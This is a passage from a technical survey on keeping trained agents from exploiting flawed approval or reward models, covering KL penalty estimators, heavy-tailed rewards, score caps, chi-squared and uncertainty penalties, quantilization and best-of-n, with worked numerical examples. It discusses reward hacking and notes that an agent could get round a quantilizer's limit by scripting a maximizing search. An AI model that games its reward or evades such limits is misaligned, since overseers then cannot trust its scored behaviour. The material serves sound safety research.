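|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | 0.69 | −0.69 | No penalty, only noise |
| k2 | ½(log ρ)² | 0.24 | 0.24 | The intended penalty |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0.19 | 0.31 | A penalty on the reversed divergence |

Both k1 and k3 are unbiased estimates of the divergence, and k3 usually varies less. The estimator k2 is slightly biased but accurate when the two policies are close. The comparison changes when training has to reduce the divergence as well as measure it. The agent's parameters affect the divergence by determining both which actions are sampled and the log-ratio of each action. Software that differentiates an estimator directly captures only the second effect. For k1 that effect averages to zero, so putting k1 in the loss function does not penalize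 divergence.

The error with k3 is subtler, and it matters more for exploits. Differentiating k3 penalizes $D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference policy's actions instead of the agent's. An action the reference policy takes one time in a thousand barely affects that average, however often the agent takes it. Tang and Munos give the resulting optimum as $\pi(a)=\beta\,\pi_0(a)/(\lambda-A(a))$, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If each action in the worked example were a single token, then at β = 2 the intended penalty would limit the exploit's probability to 0.4%, while the reversed penalty would let it reach 30%, giving a real quality of about −2.9.

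This is a common setup. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, made k3 in the loss the usual choice. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the alternatives by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems:

- **k1 subtracted from the reward** gives the correct gradient, and training was stable.
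- **k1 in the loss** made training unstable in many runs.
- **k3 subtracted from the reward** led to partial or complete collapse at all four values of β.
- **k3 in the loss** was stable but gave worse models than k1 in the reward.

With β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. These experiments based the reward on checking the answer, so they show how the choice affects training but don't measure how well each version limits exploitation of a learned approval model.

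*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) instead recommends k2 in the loss, because the exponential in k3 can become extremely large when computed for a whole sequence at once. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by calculating the divergence at each position exactly, which is possible because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Only the preceding text has to be sampled.

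The first words of a command determine what can follow, and so how far the later tokens will diverge from the reference policy. Tang and Munos show that a loss computed separately for each token misses this effect. Their correction penalizes each token by its own log-ratio plus those of all the tokens after it.

Some training methods also clip the log-ratios to keep training stable, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes this clipping in its analysis. Clipping can weaken the penalty where it matters most, on large divergences from the reference policy. An exploit that has become 200 times more likely has a log-ratio of 5.3, but with a clip at 2, the agent would be penalized as if the exploit were only about 7 times more likely.

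### A fixed coefficient or a fixed budget

Developers can cap the divergence at ε instead of fixing β, and have the agent maximize approval within that cap. The optimum has the same form as before, with β set to the value that makes the divergence equal ε. In practice, the training program adjusts β during training to keep the measured divergence near a target.

With a fixed β, switching to an approval model whose scores are twice as spread out doubles the optimization pressure without anyone intending it. With a fixed budget, the scale of the scores doesn't matter, but the agent will use the whole budget even at steps where it can gain more approval only through an exploit.

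A budget can also apply to each situation separately or to the average over all of them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) imposes it on every prompt, while *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) imposes it on the average. The difference is large for an agent, because an average of 0.1 nats per step allows 1.2 nats at one step in twelve. At those steps, that is enough to raise the probability of an exploit from one in a thousand under the reference policy to one in four.

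*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a flawed score without fixing the flaw. It also cites two large training efforts from 2025 that dropped the penalty. One used rewards computed by fixed rules, and the other did so on the grounds that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason well. Neither reason applies easily to a learned approval model, whose errors are why the penalty is used. Even for learned models, the 2022 experiments suggested that the penalty acts much like stopping training early. The penalty also offers no protection if the reference policy already uses the exploit often.

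### When very high scores are not rare enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a small KL divergence guarantees that a flawed score can do only limited harm. They found that the answer depends on the tail of the score's distribution under the reference policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c>0$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

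For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, they proved that some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of all scores above $t$ to $c/t$. Because those scores are all greater than $t$, the average score rises by at least about $c$. The divergence is at most about

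$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and take $c=10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the probability of scores above the threshold from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a divergence of about 0.15 nats from the reference policy. With a threshold of a million, the same gain in average score requires only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were light-tailed, with a chance $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, a similar gain would require about 10 nats however high the threshold.

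A second theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits how much its average can rise, and that rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the score is the sum of light-tailed real quality and a heavy-tailed error, a policy very close to the reference can have an enormous average score, but its average quality can hardly exceed the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

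If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, so there is no overoptimization. Similar results hold for a rule that picks a random output from those above a score threshold.

They then examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but found none that could raise the average score much without a large divergence from the reference policy. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce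 a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.026.

The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Light tails alone also don't prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think real quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments most likely because error and quality were not independent.

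Kwa and colleagues argue informally against fixed budgets. They consider an agent that can adjust the quality of its ordinary work, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. Once the agent has used up the budget, it can still raise its score by making its hacks more extreme, but it must then either hack less often or lower the quality of its ordinary work. When scores are already very high, lowering quality reduces the score less than hacking less often does, so they expect real quality to end up close to the reference policy's.

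### Bounded and capped scores

Many approval models rate actions within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so their scores cannot be heavy-tailed. A bounded score also limits how far the penalty's optimum can favor any one action. If the highest and lowest scores differ by $B$, then $Z$ is at least $e^{A_{\min}/\beta}$, so no action becomes more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For ratings from 0 to 1, that factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5, so an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy stays below 1%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the bound no longer limits that exploit. A fixed divergence budget has no such limit, because β falls until the agent's divergence reaches the budget.

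The bound has to apply to each score separately. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the average score. If single scores can be enormous, the agent does best by getting a few extreme scores. This brings the bounded function close to its maximum with almost no divergence from the reference policy, while real quality stays at its starting level.

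Developers can also cap the scores of an unbounded approval model. In the worked example, a cap of 1 gives the exploit and the good action the same score, so optimization can no longer favor the exploit. As β approaches zero, the agent takes the good action 99% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time, for an average real quality of 0.89. A cap of 2 would leave the exploit with the highest score, and strong optimization would still end in disaster. The cap has to be near the highest score that good actions earn.

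*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested caps on the reward during PPO training. Lowering the cap reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced it, lowering the proxy score but increasing the model's win rate. Smooth caps worked best when the reward rose quickly at first and then leveled off. One function that rose slowly and then jumped led to hacking later in training.

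Caps discard information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to respond to huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped. For step-level approval, the main danger is a lower limit on scores, which could make deleting a database look no worse than a typing error. An upper limit only hides differences among actions that the approval model already rates highly.

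### Penalties that grow faster with the density ratio

The chi-squared divergence charges more for rare actions that become common. It is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}-1,$$

the agent's average density ratio minus one. An action that has become 200 times likelier contributes its log-ratio of 5.3 to the average in the KL divergence, but the full 200 to the average in chi-squared. For any score with standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Even a heavy-tailed score therefore cannot run away at a fixed chi-squared divergence, provided its variance is finite.

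Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a guarantee about real quality. Let $r$ be the correlation between approval score and real quality over the reference policy's actions, and assume it is positive. Let $\Delta A$ and $\Delta R$ be the agent's gains in average approval and average quality over the reference policy, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_R$ the corresponding standard deviations. Then

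$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta A}{\sigma_A}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, real quality has improved. This guarantee holds even if errors depend on quality, but the developer must know $r$. A developer who samples a few hundred ordinary actions may miss the exploits and overestimate $r$.

In the worked example, $r$ is 0.44. A chi-squared penalty makes each action's density ratio grow in a straight line with its score, where a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. The table compares the two agents when both have an average approval score of 0.95:

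| Penalty | Probabilities (ordinary, good, exploit) | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.5 | 0.442, 0.359, 0.198 | 1.20 | 39.8 | −1.62 |
| Chi-squared | 0.099, 0.875, 0.026 | 1.77 | 7.4 | 0.61 |

The chi-squared agent has moved further from the reference policy, measured in nats, and is far better. The inequality guarantees it a gain in quality of at least 0.28, and the actual gain is 0.52. Overoptimization is still possible if the chi-squared penalty is weak enough. The agent then drops the ordinary action, shifts from the good action to the exploit, and ends up taking only the exploit.

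The experimental evidence for the chi-squared penalty is less striking. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and measured quality with a larger one, using five random seeds and the best coefficient for each penalty. Median quality was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all.

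They also tested both penalties on action probabilities in four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the other in one task and slightly worse in three. Penalties on the states an agent reaches worked better in those tasks, but for a single response or step they are equivalent to penalties on its actions.

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer difference when they deliberately made the scores heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each score from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the ranking but exaggerates the extremes, and then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against the altered scores. Scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and leveled off under penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes a close relative of chi-squared.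 The same happened when a model learned to write nonsensical token sequences that a reward model rated highly, so the pattern does not depend on artificially altered scores.

All of these runs used a penalty coefficient of 1. At the orders tested, the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty. Some of the added stability may therefore come from weaker optimization pressure rather than from the penalty's different shape.

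### Penalizing only uncertain scores

Another approach is to be cautious where the approval model is likely to be wrong. This requires a model that reports its uncertainty, for instance as a spread of possible scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the cautious version of the KL-penalized objective then replaces each score with

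$$\tilde A=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-A/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the possible scores. If these are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. In the worked example, with β = 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for the exploit's score, its effective score falls from 3 to 1, the same as the good action's.

Several earlier methods are special cases or approximations of this formula, which approaches the average score as β grows and the worst plausible score as β shrinks. Truncating its series expansion gives a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance among several reward models, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes as a way to avoid exploiting a single faulty model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also subtracts an uncertainty penalty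 from the score, and it keeps the KL penalty.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators with a KL penalty on only the samples with the most doubtful scores, about 10% of each batch. To find them, it compares each sample's rank under the main reward model with its rank under two small auxiliary models. An image that beats 95% of its batch by the main score but only 40% by the auxiliary scores would be a clear candidate. He and colleagues report that this prevented reward hacking and let the generator learn faster than it did with a penalty on every sample.

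Nobody has shown that this carries over from images to agents' actions. It also fails when the auxiliary models share the main model's mistake, because the exploit then looks trustworthy and incurs no penalty. An ordinary KL penalty would still penalize the exploit to some degree.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) also makes the penalty selective, but bases it on the reference model's certainty instead of the reward model's. The penalty is strong where the reference model is confident about the next token and weak where it is uncertain. This worked better than the standard penalty for teaching a model to add long numbers, a task that requires exploration. It could be risky for step-level approval, because in unfamiliar situations the reference model may be uncertain, making the penalty weak, while the approval model may also be unreliable.

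GARDO also replaces the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the agent, so that the penalty doesn't hold back progress. After each replacement, the agent can diverge by the full budget again. With a budget of 1.2 nats, an exploit that starts with a probability of 0.1% can reach 26% before the first replacement and 97% before the second.

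## Sampling from the top fraction of ordinary actions: quantilization

A KL penalty does little to stop a rare exploit from becoming common, because it depends only on the average change in the agent's behavior. Quantilization instead limits how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the best tenth.

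### The rule for a single step

At each step, the agent can apply the rule approximately by sampling:

1. Draw N actions from the reference policy in the current situation.
2. Score each one with the approval model.
3. Keep the qN actions with the highest scores.
4. Take one of these at random.

With N = 100 and q = 0.1, the agent takes one of the ten highest-scoring proposals. It uses the scores only to rank proposals, so an exploit that scores 3 million is no more likely to be chosen than one that scores 3 at the same rank. Heavy-tailed scores, which can make a KL penalty ineffective, therefore pose no special problem.

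The exact rule is the limit of this procedure as N grows. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it with a threshold $M$, the lowest score that the reference policy's actions exceed with probability at most q. The quantilizer takes action $a$ with probability

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } A(a)>M,\\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } A(a)=M,\\ 0 & \text{if } A(a)<M.\end{cases}$$

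If several actions score exactly $M$, they can share the remaining probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference policy. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the reference policy sometimes takes.

In the worked example, the ordinary action, the good action and the exploit have approval scores of 0, 1 and 3 and real qualities of 0, 1 and −10. Quantilization gives these results:

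| q | Probabilities (ordinary, good, exploit) | Average approval score | KL divergence | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900, 0.099, 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.800, 0.198, 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.990, 0.010 | 1.02 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0, 0.900, 0.100 | 1.20 | 2.45 | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 6.91 | −10 |

The best setting is q = 0.1 because the good action and the exploit together make up exactly a tenth of the reference policy's actions. A larger q adds ordinary actions to the sample, and a smaller q makes the exploit a larger share of it. Between q = 0.001 and q = 0.1, real quality is 1 − 0.011/q, which is negative when q is below 0.011.

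At q = 0.1, the agent diverges from the reference policy by 2.30 nats. A KL-penalized agent with the same divergence would take the exploit 37% of the time, giving a real quality of about −3.4.

Sampling reduces the benefit somewhat, because 100 draws often include fewer than ten good actions, and ordinary ones then fill the rest of the top ten. Picking from the top ten of 100 draws gives an average quality of about 0.77, and picking from the top 100 of 1,000 gives about 0.85.

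### Why hidden losses stay limited

Taylor's main guarantee concerns harm that the approval model fails to notice. Let $L(a)\ge 0$ be the hidden loss from action $a$. The proof first shows that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

For actions that score above $M$, the ratio is exactly 1/q, and for those below $M$ it is zero. That leaves the actions at the threshold. Suppose there is one, $a^*$, and let $p$ be the reference policy's probability of scoring above $M$. By the choice of $M$, the actions that score $M$ or more have a total probability of at least q, so $p+\pi_0(a^*)\ge q$. The probability left for $a^*$ is therefore

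$$Q(a^*)=1-\frac{p}{q}\le\frac{\pi_0(a^*)}{q}.$$

With $Q(a)\le\pi_0(a)/q$ for every action, the guarantee takes one line:

$$\sum_a Q(a)L(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\pi_0(a)L(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The developer only needs to know that 1/q times the reference policy's average harm would be tolerable (ten times for q = 0.1, a hundred times for q = 0.01), not which actions are harmful. The limit applies to the average, so it makes a disaster unlikely but still possible.

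If approval and real quality are in the same units, $L$ can be the amount by which an action's score exceeds its quality. Let $k$ be the average of $L$ under the reference policy. The quantilizer's average quality is then at least its average approval score minus $k/q$. In the worked example, the approval model overrates the exploit by 13 points, so $k$ is 0.013. At q = 0.1 the guaranteed quality is 1.02 − 0.13 = 0.89, which equals the agent's actual quality because all the hidden loss is in the top-ranked action. Losses among low-scoring actions would lower quality less, since the quantilizer would avoid those actions.

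The limit of 1/q also holds when the agent samples N actions, however small N is. Action $a$ appears $N\pi_0(a)$ times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being chosen, so the agent takes $a$ with probability at most $\pi_0(a)/q$. If the agent keeps only one action, this is best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q.

### What makes the rule optimal

Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves more approval with the same protection. Suppose a developer requires the agent's expected hidden loss to be at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the hidden losses are. All of the loss could be in a single action, so the agent must be at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy to take any given action. The agent then maximizes average approval by giving the top-scoring action its maximum allowed probability, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities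 add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

This is why the agent should choose at random instead of always taking, say, the action at the 90th percentile. If a particular block of code has a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, always writing it could multiply its contribution to the expected loss by a billion. Carey makes the same criticism of methods that add an imitation bonus to the reward and then settle on one action.

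It also explains why quantilizers don't discard the highest-scoring actions, where exploits often are. If the hidden loss could be anywhere, leaving out the top actions lowers approval without improving the worst case. In the worked example, though, leaving out the top 0.1% would remove the exploit and raise real quality from 0.89 to 1. A developer with good evidence that the errors are concentrated at the top could do better by leaving those actions out, but the cutoff has to be in the right place.

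The optimality theorem assumes that hidden errors can only make actions worse than they score. Carey worked out what happens without this assumption. In Carey's framework, an action's performance is its explicit reward, here the approval score, plus an unknown implicit reward, whose average under the reference policy is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the score but must then demonstrate it. In the table, $\mathbb{E}_Q$ and $\mathbb{E}_0$ are averages under the quantilizer and the reference policy:

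| Possible implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss, but no benefit | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_Q[A]-k/q$ |
| Any loss, and a benefit of up to $c$ | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_Q[A]-k/q-(1-q)c/q$ |
| A loss of up to $c$, and any benefit | Maximizer or imitation, whichever guarantee is higher | $\max A-c$ or $\mathbb{E}_0[A]-k$ |
| Any loss and any benefit | Imitation | $\mathbb{E}_0[A]-k$ |

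Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset losses in the reference policy's average. Suppose the approval model underrates nine in ten actions by one point and overrates the rest by nine points. These errors cancel out under the reference policy, so $k$ is zero. If the overrated actions also have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer selects only those actions and loses nine points every time.

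If benefits are unlimited, the reference policy's average doesn't limit the losses from the actions a quantilizer takes, because enormous benefits from other actions could offset them. If losses are also unlimited, the quantilizer has no guarantee. If losses cannot exceed $c$, the quantilizer can still lose $c$, as a maximizer can, and it scores lower than the maximizer.

For single steps, Taylor's assumption is often reasonable, because one tool call can do far more harm than an overseer expects but rarely does far more good. Precautions whose value is easy to miss are an exception. An approval model may give a low score to backing up a database, and a quantilizer will never make the backup if it ranks below the top fraction.

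### Reaching the same policy with a KL penalty

A KL penalty leads to the same policy if developers cap the approval scores and then make the penalty very weak. Let $c$ now be the cap, and let q be the total reference probability of all actions that score at least $c$. With capped scores, the optimal policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{c-\min\{A(a),c\}}{\beta}\right).$$

Actions that reach the cap are weighted by their reference probability. As β goes to zero, so does the weight of every other action. In the limit, only the top fraction q remains, in its original proportions, and this distribution is the q-quantilizer.

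In the worked example, the agent with a cap of 1 approaches the 0.1-quantilizer as the penalty weakens. At β = 0.5, it still takes the ordinary action 55% of the time, and its real quality is 0.40. At β = 0.2, it takes the ordinary action 6% of the time, and its real quality is 0.84. At β = 0.1, it is almost identical to the quantilizer, with a real quality of 0.89.

The two methods differ once the agent faces many situations. A cap fixes the score that counts as good enough, so q varies from step to step. If half of the reference policy's actions reach the cap, the agent becomes a 0.5-quantilizer. If only one in 100,000 does, the agent takes that action almost every time, even if it is an exploit. A quantilizer keeps the same q in both situations, which limits the damage in the second but means the agent may act on poor proposals there.

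### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three tasks adapted from standard simulated environments. The agents received a flawed reward, and Carey evaluated them on the true one.

| Task | Flawed reward | True reward | Human runs | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | Position to the right | Minus one for every time step | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
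| Hopper-RR | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance traveled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball-RR | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball there |

The quantilizers learned by imitating the fraction q of human runs with the highest flawed rewards, for values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. They therefore selected whole runs rather than single steps. Carey compared the quantilizers with agents that imitated all the runs and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the flawed reward.

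The maximizers earned high flawed rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper-RR at q = 0.01, and larger values of q made little difference there. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines, but the quantilizers consistently outperformed only the maximizers.

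The results also don't follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball-RR meets the condition for the guarantee, since its hidden penalty can only lower the score, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper-RR. Carey attributes the Hopper result to the data, in which the runs with the most forward lean were also better runs. The small number of runs may have hurt the other quantilizers. At q = 0.01 an agent has about 38 runs to imitate in Hopper-RR, but only nine in Mountain Car-RR and four in Video Pinball-RR.

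Quantilization can improve on the reference policy only if the actions in the top fraction are actually better than average. If the approval model ranks poor actions so highly that the top fraction is worse than average, plain imitation of the reference policy does better.

### Objections and replies

The guarantee allows a q-quantilizer to cause up to 1/q times the expected harm of its reference policy, so it offers less protection when that policy is already harmful. If the reference policy destroys important data once in a million steps, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so once in 100,000, and a 0.001-quantilizer once in 1,000. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. For example, a trading agent's ordinary trades might gain or lose $1,000 with equal probability. Their average result is zero, but their average loss, counting gains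 as zero, is $500. A 0.1-quantilizer's average loss could then be up to $5,000 under the guarantee, which is no restriction when each trade can lose at most $1,000. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that gains will still offset losses.

Scoring single steps helps with this objection as long as most steps are low-stakes and reversible. For the few that are neither, a developer needs another safeguard, such as asking a person to confirm. Small risks per step can also add up over a long task. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilization to policies over many steps by treating the hidden loss as an unknown penalty in the reward.

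Jermyn (2022) argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. Both problems are serious when good actions are rare. If the reference policy finds the right repair for a difficult bug once in 10,000 attempts, the agent needs a q of about 0.0001 to find it reliably. The guarantee then allows hidden loss up to 10,000 times that of the reference policy, and the agent needs around 10,000 draws for each step.

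The objection is weaker when good actions are fairly common and harmful ones much rarer. In the worked example, moving from q = 1 to q = 0.1 raises the expected harm from exploits tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but it also raises the contribution of good actions tenfold, from 0.099 to 0.99, which is a much larger gain. If exploits were ten times as common, at 1% of the reference policy's actions, and good actions made up 9%, then quantilizing at 0.1 would lower average quality from −0.01 to −0.10. The result depends on how common exploits are relative to good actions, and ranking by approval does not separate the two if the exploits score higher.

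Another objection is that a quantilizer chooses among its top actions at random, even if some of them are plainly safer than others. The developers of SatisfIA, a project on agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum, say quantilization rests on the intuition that randomness tends to increase safety. Their agents can also choose between acceptable actions by explicit measures, such as how much an action could change the world.

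Such measures are hard to design. In one SatisfIA example, an agent has a week to obtain 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The researchers tried two similar rules intended to discourage extreme behavior. Under one, the agent harvested the maximum on the first two days, and under the other it did nothing for four days and then harvested the maximum on the last two. The researchers concluded that an agent should not strictly minimize any such measure and should keep some randomness. A safety measure is also an imperfect score, but it can be combined with quantilization. The agent can reject actions that fail a safety check and then choose at random among the best of the rest. Rejecting some of the reference policy's actions loosens the limit on density ratios, and rejecting half of them doubles it.

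Random sampling is useful only if it follows the reference policy, because a quantilizer's protection comes from keeping rare actions fairly rare. Sampling uniformly from the top tenth of all possible strings of text would be just as random, but nearly all of those strings are nonsense that the approval model has never seen.

An agent that settles for "good enough" might also do so by building a maximizer. A coding agent could write a script that tries thousands of patches and submits the one with the highest approval score, which would move the search outside the limit. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if the reference policy would rarely do so. This gives some protection against the agent starting an unrestricted AI system, but much less against it writing scripts that search for good settings, because programmers write those all the time.

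### Quantilization with language models

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. One obstacle, SatisfIA's researchers point out, is that ranking whole policies soon becomes infeasible because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. Ranking the actions at a single step is much easier. Systems that use step-level approval already include a language model that can supply the samples and an approval model that can score them.

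The choice of reference policy affects what the guarantee means. The forum note *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests viewing a language model with a prompt as a quantilizer over human writing, with q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt. That probability is tiny for most prompts, so the guarantee relative to human writing is very weak, even if the agent then quantilizes only mildly relative to the prompted model.

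Recent work on language models tends to limit selection in other ways. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) discusses regularized versions of best-of-n sampling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses that look unlike the model's typical output. In the worked example, a penalty of more than 2 points on the exploit would rank it below the good action and solve the problem entirely, which a quantilizer cannot do. But the penalty has to be large for exploits and small for good actions, whereas a quantilizer needs no estimate of where the approval model is wrong.

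The methods can be combined, because the limit of 1/q holds for any ranking. An agent could rank its proposals by the penalized score and pick at random from the top tenth. If the penalty missed an exploit, the exploit would still become at most ten times as likely.

Developers can also build quantilization into training, so that the trained model needs only one sample per step instead of many. They would sample actions from the reference policy in each situation, keep the top tenth by approval score, and train the model to imitate those, much as Carey's agents imitated the top human runs. The guarantee then holds only as far as the imitation is accurate. Repeating the process multiplies the optimization pressure, so a second round that starts from the new model allows density ratios of up to 100 relative to the original reference policy. In the worked example, two rounds at q = 0.1 have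 the same effect as one at q = 0.01, and real quality falls from 0.89 to −0.10.

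## Choosing the best of n samples at each step

In best-of-n sampling, a quantilizer draws n new actions from the reference policy at each step and takes the one with the highest approval score. The method needs no training, and its only setting is n. A small n limits exploitation because the draws seldom include a rare exploit.

### How far n draws can shift the choice

Let $F(a)$ be the probability that an action from the reference policy scores no higher than action $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than $a$ only if all n do, which has probability $F(a)^n$. If no two actions have the same score, the agent therefore takes $a$ with probability

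$$\pi_n(a)=F(a)^n-F^-(a)^n\le n\big(F(a)-F^-(a)\big)=n\,\pi_0(a).$$

The inequality holds because the slope of $u^n$ never exceeds n between 0 and 1. The bound also holds when scores tie, by the counting argument above for sampled quantilizers. No action becomes more than n times as likely as under the reference policy, so the expected hidden loss is at most n times the reference policy's. Here n corresponds to a quantilizer's 1/q.

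The KL divergence has a well-known formula. If every single action is very unlikely and no scores tie, the chosen action's quantile $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, and

$$D=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The formula counts every move to a higher quantile as a change in behavior, but a common action covers a range of quantiles, and moving within that range doesn't change what the agent does. Ties also make the formula overstate the divergence, because the agent chooses among equally scored actions in the same proportions as the reference policy. In the paper's simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69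 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

The formula's error depends on the type of step. If no action has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For blocks of code that each have a probability below one in a million, that is less than 0.0002 nats at n = 10. For a click on one of ten buttons, the formula can be far too high. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate based on the chosen output's probability under the reference policy, which a language model can calculate. This estimate never exceeds the formula's value, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support their conjecture that on average it doesn't understate the divergence.

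In the worked example, the ordinary action, the good action and the exploit have real qualities of 0, 1 and −10, and best-of-n gives these results:

| n | Probabilities (ordinary, good, exploit) | True KL divergence | Formula | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900, 0.099, 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.656, 0.340, 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.349, 0.641, 0.010 | 0.89 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
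| 22 | 0.098, 0.880, 0.022 | 1.77 | 2.14 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.005, 0.946, 0.049 | 2.30 | 2.93 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.000, 0.905, 0.095 | 2.44 | 3.62 | −0.05 |
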